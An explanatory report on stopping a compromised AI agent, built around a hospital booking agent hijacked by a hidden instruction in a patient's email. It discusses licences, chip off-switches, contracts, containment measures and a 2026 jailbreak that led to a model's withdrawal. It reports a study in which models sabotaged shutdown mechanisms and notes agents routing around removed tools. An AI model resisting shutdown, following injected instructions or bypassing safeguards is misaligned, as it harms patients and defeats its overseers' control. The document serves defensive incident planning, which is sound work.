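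Recovery from a failure can cause trouble too, because every stopped copy requests a new licence at once. OpenAI had a similar problem when a protective mechanism paused some of its scheduling. Other automated systems kept queuing changes during the pause. When it ended, the changes all ran at once, which took several inference engines out of service and disrupted several models for about 30 minutes. A licence server should therefore make returning customers wait for random intervals, which also spreads out their later renewals.

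Different parts of an agent can have different licences. The hospital group might accept a one-hour licence for text messages but let the booking calendar run without a licence or with one that lasts for weeks. If the whole agent had a single short licence, a fault at the developer could close every appointment desk in the group.

### Off-switches in the chip

Anyone with a copy of the weights can avoid a software licence check by running them in a program that doesn't include it. A check inside the chip would apply whatever program was running. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks across each AI chip. Each block would control an ordinary but essential operation, such as addition or routing data, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip.

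Each block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into the circuit, then adds to its allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance, and at zero the block halts the part of the chip it controls. An old licence doesn't work again because the next random number will be different. Petrie puts the chance of a repeat at about one in 10^25, even after five years of licences for a million chips.

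The circuits would take up little room. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

Petrie chose an expiring allowance because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. But a broken connection eventually stops honest users too, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop permanently, so the authoriser needs backups in several places. Petrie also recommends requiring several independent parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips, to protect against key theft.

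This is the wrong tool for most compromised systems. Petrie was mainly worried about people using 10,000 or more chips without permission. The basic design stops a chip whatever it is doing, so cutting off the chips that run the hospital's agent would also stop any other work on them. With three-day licences, a constantly busy chip would keep running for a day and a half on average after the authoriser refused to renew. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular weights or approved tasks, which would help more with a single bad model.

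Chips with these blocks would also take years to design and manufacture, and replacing the chips already in use would take even longer. Petrie had earlier proposed a version in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. This version would be available sooner but would be more exposed to physical attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, still describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

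The industry disagrees about whether to build such a channel. In September 2025, a month after Nvidia's security chief rejected kill switches in chips, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, called for them. Ho argued that safety software depends on the hardware beneath it following instructions, and that models are too "devious" for anyone to rely on that, according to TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*. Nvidia worried that control of such a switch could be stolen. Petrie's shared keys would make that harder, but the buyer of a chip would still have to trust its designers, its manufacturer and everyone who holds a key.

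### Requests, approvals and logs

Cryptography can verify that an order came from the right key, but not that the person using the key had a good reason. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question how to protect a national or international off-switch from human hackers and from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut down other AI systems. A developer's channel to its customers is smaller but needs similar protection, both from outsiders and from the developer's own staff.

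The usual first step is to have one person request an intervention and another approve it. Cloudflare (2024), which runs a large network of servers, described a similar internal system. Each employee has an individual account with permissions that fit their job, and nobody can change a production system without approval. An AI developer could have the engineer on call make the request and someone outside that engineer's team approve it.

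The second person needed to approve an action may not answer at three in the morning. One solution is to let a single engineer pause a limited function for, say, two hours, after which the pause ends unless somebody else has approved it. This limits the harm from a mistaken or malicious pause. New models should always require the full set of signatures.

Each request should name the customer, the function and an end time. A request such as "Pause text messages at this hospital group until 5 a.m." is much safer than a general power over the agent. The system should enforce these limits through its keys, as with the night staff's key for the settings file, because an intruder won't follow written policy. The designers of The Update Framework also assume that some keys will leak, and want the keys that machines use automatically to pose no immediate danger if leaked.

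The customer should be able to read a log of everything that passes through the channel, including who asked, who approved, the reason, the exact command and the time. The log should also include refused and failed attempts, since a string of them may be the first sign of a stolen key. It should reach the customer's own storage as events happen, so the developer can't quietly edit it later. If the texts stop at night, the hospital's IT staff can find out within minutes whether the developer stopped them or something broke.

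People also need to practise using the channel. In September 2026 a monitor flagged an OpenAI training run within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and people were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI, so a delay of 35 seconds matters little by comparison.

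In August, OpenAI wrote that teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If this rule applied to the September run, nobody followed it in time. A drill would probably have exposed the confusion, particularly if held at night with the usual decision-maker away. When a customer such as the hospital runs the model, it should take part in the drill, which should include a real pause of the text messages so that staff can practise telephoning patients.

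A customer veto over updates is easy to build. Under The Update Framework, the customer's own software controls whether to download the developer's updates. The hospital can go further by keeping its own signed list of models that passed its tests and setting its computers to install only files on both its list and the developer's. A thief who stole all the developer's keys would then still need the hospital's keys to get a model installed.

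Letting the customer veto a pause is riskier, because the intruder who hijacked the booking agent may also have an administrator's password and could use it to cancel the developer's pause. If the hospital wants the right to overrule a pause, it could require approval from two named employees, at least one of them by telephone. The contract and the update settings should determine which of these arrangements a customer accepts by default.

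### Copies that no channel reaches

Someone has to physically carry data into an isolated network. A signed update can come on a disk and pass the same checks, but the developer can't send an urgent order to an isolated model, such as the Claude copies in the Pentagon's classified systems. An expiring licence could stop an isolated copy without any message, but a military customer would have good reason to refuse one, since the model might shut down during an operation if the courier bringing the renewal was late.

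Developers also can't reach open-weight models or stolen copies, because whoever holds the weights can run them without the software that checks for updates and licences. The same is true of a customer-run copy whose owner has removed the update service or never agreed to have one. Off-switches in future chips won't affect chips people already own.

If a copy runs on rented machines, the cloud company can still intervene, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this measure as deployable now. But customers can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and a cloud company has no control over computers in someone's own building.

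## Getting consent before anything goes wrong

The developer can pause the hospital's text messages through the update channel, but it still needs the hospital's consent. The hospital should agree long before any incident. If one happens at night, the only person who can sign for the hospital may be asleep, and the intruder who hijacked the agent may be reading the hospital's email. The usual solution is advance consent, given in a contract or a setting.

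### What the agreement has to settle

Consent is more useful when the contract specifies which actions the developer may take. If the contract allowed "any action needed to protect security", the hospital could later argue that it never meant to allow a new model, and a careful developer might do nothing for fear of that argument.

Advance consent starts with defining the events that allow the developer to act. The US agencies' definition of a control incident would be a poor trigger because it leaves out attacks like the one on the booking agent. It's better to describe what the agent does, such as texting links that nobody at the hospital approved, since the developer may see that before it knows the cause. The agencies also define near misses, which National Law Review describes as events that posed a foreseeable risk of becoming control incidents. A near miss is a good reason to call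 the hospital but probably not to stop the agent.

The agreement also has to name the permitted actions and the systems they may affect. Permission to pause texts doesn't cover replacing the model, and permission from the hospital group doesn't cover a private clinic that later connects its own calendar to the agent. The agreement needs a separate limit on what data the developer may read, because the developer may have to read some texts to find out whether they are false, and a text can reveal that someone has an appointment at a cancer clinic.

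Without a deadline for notice, the hospital could wait a long time to hear about a problem. According to TechRadar, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. A deadline that starts when the developer learns of a problem wouldn't have shortened the 72-day delay, so the hospital also needs a way to detect problems early.

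The hospital should name the people who can object. The permission should also expire, because the developer can be sold. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for instance, let the company transfer its rights to a buyer of substantially all its business.

### What three suppliers' terms allow

Most customers accept a supplier's standard contract. The table compares the main terms of the standard contracts from Anthropic, OpenAI (May 2025 version) and Google Cloud (as of April 2026). All three mainly cover services that run on the supplier's own computers.

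| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security grounds for suspension | "a risk to or attack on any of the Services" | If "necessary to prevent or terminate a Security Emergency" | To protect its services or other customers, or for "suspected unauthorized third-party access" |
| Notice of suspension | "reasonable efforts to provide written notice", with no deadline | Reasonable efforts to notify beforehand, but it may act first where necessary | For an emergency suspension, reasons on request, as soon as reasonably possible |
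| Scope and restoration | Part or all of the service; reasonable efforts to restore it after the cause is gone | Reasonable efforts to "narrowly tailor" the suspension and restore access promptly | Part or all of the service; Google lifts the suspension once the cause is gone |
| Changes to the service or model | The clauses on services and suspension set no notice period | Email if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do; the customer may then leave | 12 months' notice before ending a service without a similar replacement, except for reasons such as "a material security risk" |
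| Liability | None for a suspension; otherwise up to 12 months' fees | Up to 12 months' payments, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Up to 12 months' fees for the service, with exceptions such as fraud |

In September, Google amended its terms to widen its rights to suspend customers who might not pay and to end contracts over breaches that can't be fixed, according to *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Neither change deals specifically with hijacked systems.

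The suppliers wrote these triggers mainly to protect their own services. If the hospital's agent ran on a hosted model, the hidden line in a patient's email would be an attack on the hospital more than on Anthropic. Google Cloud may act at once to protect its other customers and their users, but that wording doesn't cover the hospital's own patients. Both companies could probably rely on their usage policies instead, because the agent is now sending scam links. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, apparently an older contract, covered this more directly by allowing suspension to prevent a "credible risk of harm" to any third party.

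The weak promises about notice matter more to a hospital than to someone experimenting with a chatbot. In 2018 suspicious activity led Google to suspend a system that a company used to monitor hundreds of wind turbines and dozens of solar plants. The company had no phone number to call and the customer chat was off, according to eWeek's *Google Criticized for Shutting Down Cloud Account Without Warning*. Google apologised and promised more notice. Customers who build their own version of ChatGPT, called a GPT, have even less protection, since OpenAI's *Service Terms* let the company remove it at any time without notice. Yet OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* require the company's own suppliers to report an actual or suspected security incident in writing within 48 hours. A hospital could reasonably ask an AI developer for the same commitment.

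NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article by a law firm, advises customers to negotiate remedies for suspensions, but concedes that this is hard to do for cheap, off-the-shelf services. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a vendor may also substitute a new model or widen its access to customer information, and that existing contracts may not require adequate notice. OpenAI's terms, for example, might not require an email about a new model that is just as capable but words its texts to patients differently.

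### Why permission to suspend stops at the customer's computers

A supplier can suspend a hosted model by no longer running it on its own machines. To change a model on the hospital's machines, the supplier has to use a computer that someone else controls, and it needs that person's authorisation to do so.

None of the suspension clauses in the table grants a right to enter a customer's own computers. Google Cloud may review customers' data and applications when it investigates a possible violation of its usage policy, but this permission covers only review, and only of material that customers keep with Google. OpenAI receives "the limited rights that are reasonably necessary" to deliver its services. A lawyer might argue that a security fix is part of delivering the service, but this argument seems weak because the contract covers access to OpenAI's own systems. A developer that relied on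 such an argument and lost could face a computer-misuse charge.

The hospital therefore has to grant access separately. It may want something in return, such as its own way to stop the developer's system. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says some companies already ask AI vendors for such terms because they can't just shut off software that runs elsewhere.

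### Who can consent for whom

Each party can give permission only for what it controls. In the hospital's case, that involves at least five groups.

| Who | What they can agree to | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Use of its weights, update service and staff | The hospital can stop the agent but usually can't repair the model |
| Cloud host | Suspending the machines it rents out | The hospital can still stop the agent from its own account |
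| Operator (the hospital group) | Pausing or changing its copy, reading its logs and using its logins | The developer can send a warning or withhold its own services, but has no permission to enter |
| End users (staff, and patients who book) | Use of their own accounts and devices | The hospital can still pause the agent and book by telephone |
| People whose data is inside | Some uses of their data | A pause that reads no data can go ahead; the hospital needs another legal ground for sharing the data |

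The cloud host owns the machines, but it can't let the developer into the part the hospital rents. The host can stop the machines itself, but this may shut down more than the compromised system. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, when Google suspends a project, it shuts down whatever is running and users lose access. If the hospital kept everything in one project, suspension would stop the false texts but also take down the booking calendar, and staff might be unable to reach the logs they need to investigate.

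The developer may also lack permission if the hospital buys its agent from a software firm that licenses the model, because the hospital may then have no contract with the developer. The software firm can pass on the hospital's permission, but can't grant more than the hospital gave. One remedy is a direct contract between the hospital and the developer. For example, the terms for customers using Claude through Google's cloud created an agreement between Anthropic and the customer (Anthropic, 2024).

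Suppliers usually leave the operator to get consent from everyone further down the chain. OpenAI requires customers to obtain any consents OpenAI needs from their users, and Google Cloud makes customers responsible for consents to its handling of their data. Such clauses determine which company is at fault if a consent is missing, but they don't mean that a patient whom nobody asked has consented.

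Patients' consent often isn't necessary, because EU and UK data protection law allows a hospital to use personal data on other legal grounds, such as its task of providing care. A developer that reads texts on the hospital's behalf still needs a contract limiting it to the hospital's instructions. In the United States, OpenAI and Google both bar customers from using their services for health information protected by the HIPAA privacy law unless the customers sign an additional agreement. So one patient's objection to sharing data can't prevent a fraud against everyone else from being stopped, but the hospital may be able to leave that patient's messages out of what it shares.

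### Automatic updates under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers to be able to fix vulnerabilities through updates. Where applicable, these updates must install automatically by default, with an easy way for users to opt out. Manufacturers must also tell users about available updates and let them postpone installation for a time.

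These rules apply from 11 December 2027. They will cover products already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities, and to inform affected users.

The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. This includes a talking toy with a language model, an AI coding program on a laptop, and probably a packaged model that a hospital runs itself. It also covers remote computing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs for one of its functions. But a model that customers reach only through a website or programming interface is generally a service outside the Act.

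Open-source software is largely exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. That may exempt some open-weight models, although the Act defines open source by its source code and doesn't mention weights. Medical devices have their own rules, but those probably don't cover an agent that only books appointments.

Even if the Act covers the hospital's model, its default of automatic updates may not apply. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read its rules, exclude products whose users wouldn't reasonably expect automatic updates, such as those used in professional networks, especially in critical settings where an update could disrupt operations. A hospital's booking system seems to fit that description.

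The rules are also awkward to apply to AI models. Manufacturers must deliver security updates separately from new features where that is technically feasible. A filter that blocks one attack is easy to deliver separately, but retraining a model to close a backdoor may also change how it answers ordinary questions. Leaving automatic updates on also doesn't permit the developer to read patients' messages, since a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent under EU data protection law.

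### What an opt-out should mean in an emergency

The Act gives manufacturers no express right to override an opt-out in an emergency. A contract could add one, and there are good arguments for and against that.

Customers often opt out of updates because updates can break things, and developers have the least time to test in an emergency. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over a 2024 update that, by Delta's account, reached its computers even though Delta had turned off automatic updates. Letting developers override an opt-out in an emergency would also weaken customers' protection if someone stole control of the update channel, because the thief could call any malicious update an emergency.

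On the other hand, the patients who receive false payment links never opted out of updates. Some customers will have turned updates off years ago to avoid a restart and then forgotten. If the developer has a working fix and the hospital ignores it for a week, much of the harm falls on other people.

The harm to patients is a strong reason to stop the texts, but that doesn't require a new model. An opt-out should therefore still protect the customer from changes it hasn't approved. In return, the customer could promise either to install an urgent fix or to switch off the affected function until it has tested the fix. This works well for texts but less well for the booking calendar, where the hospital may have to accept some risk while it tests.

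### What NIST's workshop wanted in contracts

A contract has to cover how a failure will be investigated as well as how the agent will be stopped. According to ExecutiveGov, the report on NIST's May 2026 workshop notes that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may hold the technical records and the means of repair. Participants wanted contracts to provide for audit rights, incident notification, commitments on evidence and clear communication channels. Suppliers do not have to follow these workshop recommendations.

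Evidence is the hardest item for a hospital to settle. MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between preserving an agent's prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The hospital can reduce this conflict by keeping the full record itself and giving the developer a redacted copy.

### An example clause for the hospital

The clause below assumes that the hospital group buys directly from the developer and runs its own copy of the model. This simplified example omits the definitions and data protection terms that a real contract would also need. The clause leaves liability to the main contract, so a cap like those in the table could limit what the hospital group recovers for a mistaken pause.

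> 1. The Developer may act under this clause when it has recorded reasonable grounds to believe that the Agent is texting patients without the Hospital's authority, whatever the cause.

The clause covers a hijacked agent, a stolen login, a tampered model and an agent that starts sending strange messages on its own. The developer doesn't have to know which of these has happened, but must write down its grounds before it acts. The developer can't use the clause to collect an unpaid bill.

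> 2. The Developer may pause the Agent's texts on the copies listed in Schedule A, using only the agreed update channel. It may take no other action on the Hospital's systems.

The developer may send one command. It may not pause the calendar, install a model or log in to the hospital's cloud account to look around, even if it thinks that would help. If the hospital sets up another copy, the developer may not intervene in it until the hospital adds it to the schedule.

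> 3. To check a suspected incident, the Developer may read the Agent's texts from the previous 24 hours and the log of steps that produced them, after the Hospital's software has removed names and telephone numbers. The Developer will delete its copy after 30 days, and the Hospital will keep the full record for one year.

This is enough to recognise a false payment link, but it doesn't allow the developer to routinely read texts to look for problems. The hospital therefore needs an automatic alert, for example when a text links to an unapproved site. Even with names removed, the time and place of an unusual appointment may identify a patient, so data protection law may still apply.

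> 4. A pause ends after two hours unless a second authorised employee of the Developer approves it, and after 24 hours unless the Hospital extends it.

One engineer, acting alone at night, can turn off the texts, but only for a day. If nobody at the hospital answers in that time, the false texts resume. The hospital could instead agree to keep texts off until someone replies, but then the developer's power would last indefinitely if nobody did.

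> 5. The Developer will telephone the Hospital's duty manager within 15 minutes of starting a pause and send written reasons within 24 hours. It will report any other incident or near miss affecting the Agent within 48 hours of learning of it.

The developer may pause the model before calling, but must call soon afterwards so that staff have a chance to start phoning patients before many of them miss a reminder.

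> 6. Two people named in Schedule B, acting together, may end a pause at any time. At least one must confirm by telephone.

The hospital can overrule the developer even if the developer turns out to be right. An intruder with one stolen password can't.

> 7. The Hospital decides whether to install a new version. If the Developer marks an update as urgent, the Hospital will install it or switch off the affected function within 24 hours. The Hospital need not switch off the booking calendar.

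The hospital can still opt out of changes, but it promises not to leave a dangerous texting function running while it decides whether to accept one. If it breaks this promise, the developer can claim breach of contract but still has no right to install the update itself.

> 8. Two people named in Schedule B may withdraw this consent in writing at any time. It also ends after 12 months, or when another company takes control of the Developer, unless the Hospital signs again. Changes to the Developer's standard terms do not widen this consent.

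The last sentence matters because suppliers can often change their terms without a new signature. Anthropic and Google Cloud can generally do so on 30 days' notice, and Google treats continued use as consent. The hospital can enforce a withdrawal itself by removing the developer's pause key from its computers' list of trusted keys. The developer may then refuse to supply new versions, but the hospital's computers will reject any pause order it sends.

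## Choosing between limiting, patching and shutting down

Under the example clause, the developer may pause the agent's texts and nothing else. The hospital has to choose every other measure, perhaps at night and before anyone knows the cause. It may do too little, so that patients keep receiving false payment links, or do too much and close a booking service that still works for most people.

### Seven measures, from mildest to most drastic

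In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed measures a developer can take with a deployed model: limit who uses it, how often they use it, what it can do and what they use it for, or shut it down. They wanted developers to combine these measures and target them narrowly.

Their list deals mainly with access to the model. An agent also has access to other systems, so the table below adds revoking credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The table also lists returning to an earlier version, which they mention only in passing, as a separate measure.

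| Measure | Harm it stops | What it leaves running | What it breaks | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or restrict use | Harm that depends on volume or comes from known users | The fault, at a lower rate or for fewer users | Heavy legitimate use | Lift the limit, within minutes |
| Revoke one credential | Anything the agent or a thief does with that login | The model and every other login | Every task and program that shares the login | Issue a new credential, within hours |
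| Remove a tool or capability | One kind of action, such as sending texts | The agent's other tools | The function that staff relied on | Switch it back on and clear the backlog |
| Add a filter | Requests or outputs that fit a known pattern | Attacks that take a different form | Harmless requests that look similar | Remove it at once, or spend weeks making it more precise |
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that arrived after that version | Older faults and the attacker's way in | Fixes and work added since then | Reinstall the newer version, if someone kept it |
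| Suspend the agent | All its new output | Instructions it has already sent | The whole service | Resume within minutes and clear the backlog |
| Shut down the model | All use on computers the rescuer controls | Copies elsewhere and completed actions | Every product that depends on the model | Days or weeks; never, if someone destroys the only copy |

A speed limit works best against harm that needs volume, such as a flood of spam. It would do little for the hospital, since a compromised model limited to ten texts an hour could still defraud ten patients an hour. A delay would help more. Perez proposes holding some actions for a set time before they become irreversible, as a bank holds a transfer before settling it. If every text were held for ten minutes, staff could delete the false ones, but the hospital would have to set up the queue beforehand.

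Revoking a credential is the obvious response to a stolen key, and it's also useful against a hijacked agent if the agent has a separate login for each system. If a hospital's agent uses one login for both text messages and the calendar, the hospital can't cut off its access to one without cutting off the other.

Restricting a system's capabilities can make a full withdrawal unnecessary. In 2023 the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. Perez explains that a software update added driver alerts and restrictions, and no car had to leave the road. But an agent that loses a tool may look for another way to finish its task. If the hospital blocks the agent from sending texts but still lets it write in the calendar, the agent could put the false link in appointment notes.

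O'Brien and colleagues also list a session reset, which makes a model start afresh after a set number of exchanges. This wouldn't help the hospital, because the attacker's instructions are in the agent's saved notes. Returning to last month's model wouldn't help either if the agent kept the notes. The hospital would have to restore the notes from before the hostile email arrived, then stop the attacker from sending it again.

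Sometimes narrow measures fail. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to get past the filters on another company's model faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping the service open for trusted customers, but concludes that attackers could break into their accounts, so it removes the model for everyone. It helps safety-critical customers switch to weaker models or human staff.

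### How stopping can injure people

Whether a rescuer in doubt should stop the system depends on what the system is doing. Perez compares four kinds of stop, using an escalator, a process plant, a railway and a network of AI agents as examples.

Anyone can see the danger on an escalator, and stopping it usually helps. But a sudden stop can throw riders forward, so Washington's escalators had a gentler stop for non-emergencies, which let the steps travel up to a metre and a half before halting. A chemical plant is harder to stop because it holds hot material under pressure. An abrupt halt can cause the runaway reaction or gas leak that the operators wanted to prevent, so trained staff shut the plant down in a fixed order.

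Stopping one train affects the trains around it. If a passenger on a modern British train pulls the alarm between stations, the brakes don't apply automatically. The driver decides whether to stop there or go on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. But passengers also need to know that someone has heard them. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

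A network of agents may need an orderly shutdown, and several companies may each control only part of it. Perez identifies six places where a rescuer could act: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. None of these interventions is a complete stop, and cutting the power may also destroy the logs that investigators need. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but doesn't define that state.

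The rail disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 shows why that matters. A freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the town. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

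Before stopping the booking agent, the hospital should find out what depends on it. If the agent has told patients to expect a text with a new appointment time, stopping it may leave some of them waiting for a text that never comes. A sensible order would be to hold the queue of outgoing texts, revoke the agent's write access, copy its notes and logs, and only then suspend it. Meanwhile, staff should call patients who have appointments the next morning.

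None of these steps should depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Such tests are artificial, and Perez found only two cases of resistance among the 1,213 real incidents. Still, it takes little effort to use controls outside the agent, such as revoking its login, which works regardless of what the model writes.

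### Working out the cost for the hospital

A simple formula can help the hospital choose. Let p be the probability that the agent is really compromised, and L the loss per hour if it is and nobody acts. A measure removes a share r of that loss and costs c, which the hospital pays even if the alarm turns out to be false. Over one hour, the expected total cost is:

(1 − r)pL + c

Suppose the hospital is considering three measures, with invented figures for each. Revoking the agent's write access would still let it read requests and suggest bookings, but staff would have to enter them. This removes 70% of the loss and costs 2,000 euros in staff time. The remaining 30% allows for other harm, such as leaks of patient data that the agent can still read. Rolling back the agent and its notes removes 85% of the loss and costs 6,000 euros, partly because staff have to re-enter recent work. A full stop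 removes all further loss but costs 20,000 euros. The table gives the resulting costs in euros.

| Measure | p = 0.3, L = 50,000 | p = 0.9, L = 50,000 | p = 0.9, L = 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15,000 | 45,000 | 270,000 |
| Revoke write access | 6,500 | 15,500 | 83,000 |
| Roll back | 8,250 | 12,750 | 46,500 |
| Full stop | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The best choice differs in each case. In the first, the hospital might have a single automatic alert, which could be false, and revoking write access is cheapest. In the second, a patient has called about a strange payment link, so the hospital is fairly sure the agent is compromised, and rolling back is cheapest. In the third, the agent is sending links to patients at every hospital in the group, and shutting it down costs less than half as much as rolling back.

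The best measure depends only on the expected loss, pL, so the hospital can work out in advance where the choice changes. Below about 2,900 euros, none of the measures is worth its cost. Revoking write access is best up to about 26,700 euros, rolling back is best up to about 93,300, and a full stop is best above that. If the possible loss is 50,000 euros an hour, a full stop is never the cheapest of the three, even if p is 1. If the possible loss is 300,000, a full stop is cheapest once p passes about 0.31.

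This comparison leaves out combinations of measures. If revoking write access and rolling back work independently, together they leave 0.3 × 0.15, or 4.5%, of the loss and cost 8,000 euros. In the second case the total is 10,025 euros, lower than for any single measure. The two may not be independent, though, because the same leak could get past both.

It also covers only one hour. In the second case the expected loss reaches 93,300 euros after just over two hours. At that point a full stop would be the best single measure if it still cost 20,000 euros, but the cost of keeping the booking desk closed also rises over time.

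Using a single figure for r is probably the biggest weakness, because a measure's effect depends on the cause. If a thief is using a stolen login, rolling back the agent removes almost none of the loss, while revoking that login removes nearly all of it. The hospital often won't know the cause at first, which is a reason to start with a quick, reversible measure, even if it looks slightly more expensive, and to decide again when staff know more.

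A total in euros also doesn't show who pays. The patients lose the money, the hospital pays for the extra staff, and the developer may pay nothing. A missed cancer scan belongs in c as well, although nobody can price it well. The hospital can reduce c by preparing to work without the agent. Perez argues that hospitals should have a legal duty to maintain a minimum service when an AI system stops, enough to decide which patients need care first. If a printed appointment list and a telephone rota halved the cost of a full stop to 10,000 euros, a full stop would be the cheapest option in the second case too, slightly cheaper than the combination.

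### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but the company had to cut off every customer to comply. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and nobody had hijacked the models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that sent requests about subjects such as hacking to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

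Amazon researchers then used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, according to media reports summarised by Nolan (2026). Concern about unauthorised Chinese access reportedly also contributed to the government's decision.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two differing accounts of the next day. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals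 inside and outside the United States.

The order took effect immediately, and nationality is hard to check in real time. An internet address may show roughly where someone is, but a French engineer in Boston could share one with an American colleague. When a business builds a model into its own software, the developer may not know who is using it. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. The company also asked Amazon Web Services, which resells its models, to revoke access in every region, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express's *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*.

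Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers could switch to one if their software allowed it. But National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies might lose service even if all their users were American. It advised them to look for internal tools and agents that called either model, including software that automatically adopts the newest version.

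Over the next two weeks, Anthropic, Amazon and the government examined the jailbreak. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. In the hospital's formula, Anthropic was arguing that r was close to zero, because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could use another model. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other researchers could check it by running the same tests on the other models.

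The new filter that Anthropic trained during those weeks blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, just over eighteen days after users lost it.

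Two narrower measures might have spared most customers. The first was an allowlist of customers approved in advance, like the emergency services that keep access in one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues. If some American organisations had already checked their employees' nationality, Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving those organisations on the first night. But collecting nationality records from millions of ordinary users would be intrusive, and an allowlist based on nationality wouldn't have fixed the jailbreak, which worked just as well for Americans.

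The other was the filter, which dealt with the jailbreak itself and let everyone use the models again. But even if Anthropic had had it ready on 12 June, installing it wouldn't have satisfied an order restricting who could use the models. The company would still have had to persuade the government, within a few hours, to accept the filter instead.

Filters also take time to get right. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a separate change in which Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology filter and retraining the filter to allow more harmless requests. A developer that needs a filter within hours will probably have to accept a crude one and refine it later.

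The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure, but in June the company had to make that argument after the models were already offline.

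## Acting without the owner's approval

Suppose the hospital group never signed the example clause, or signed it and later withdrew consent. The developer learns that the booking agent is texting patients false payment links, and nobody at the hospital answers the phone. The developer may warn people, shut off any service it runs on its own computers, and ask the cloud host to intervene. It generally may not access the hospital's machines or change anything on them, because that would probably be a crime in the United States and the United Kingdom, even if the developer only wanted to help.

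The table ranks seven actions by legal risk, from lowest to highest, for a rescuer who has neither the owner's consent nor a court order.

| Action | Legal risk | Where the risk comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the owner, other victims or the police | Very low | Revealing confidential data, or accusing the wrong person |
| Refuse further service from one's own computers | Low | Breach of contract, if the contract doesn't allow suspension |
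| Revoke one's own keys | Low, if the contract provides for it | Breach of contract, and possibly an offence if this disables software on the owner's machines |
| Ask the host to act | Low to moderate | A careless accusation that takes an innocent customer offline |
| Send an update the owner has declined | High, if it installs anyway | Changing a computer without permission |
| Enter the owner's system | High | Unauthorised access, even if the rescuer changes nothing |
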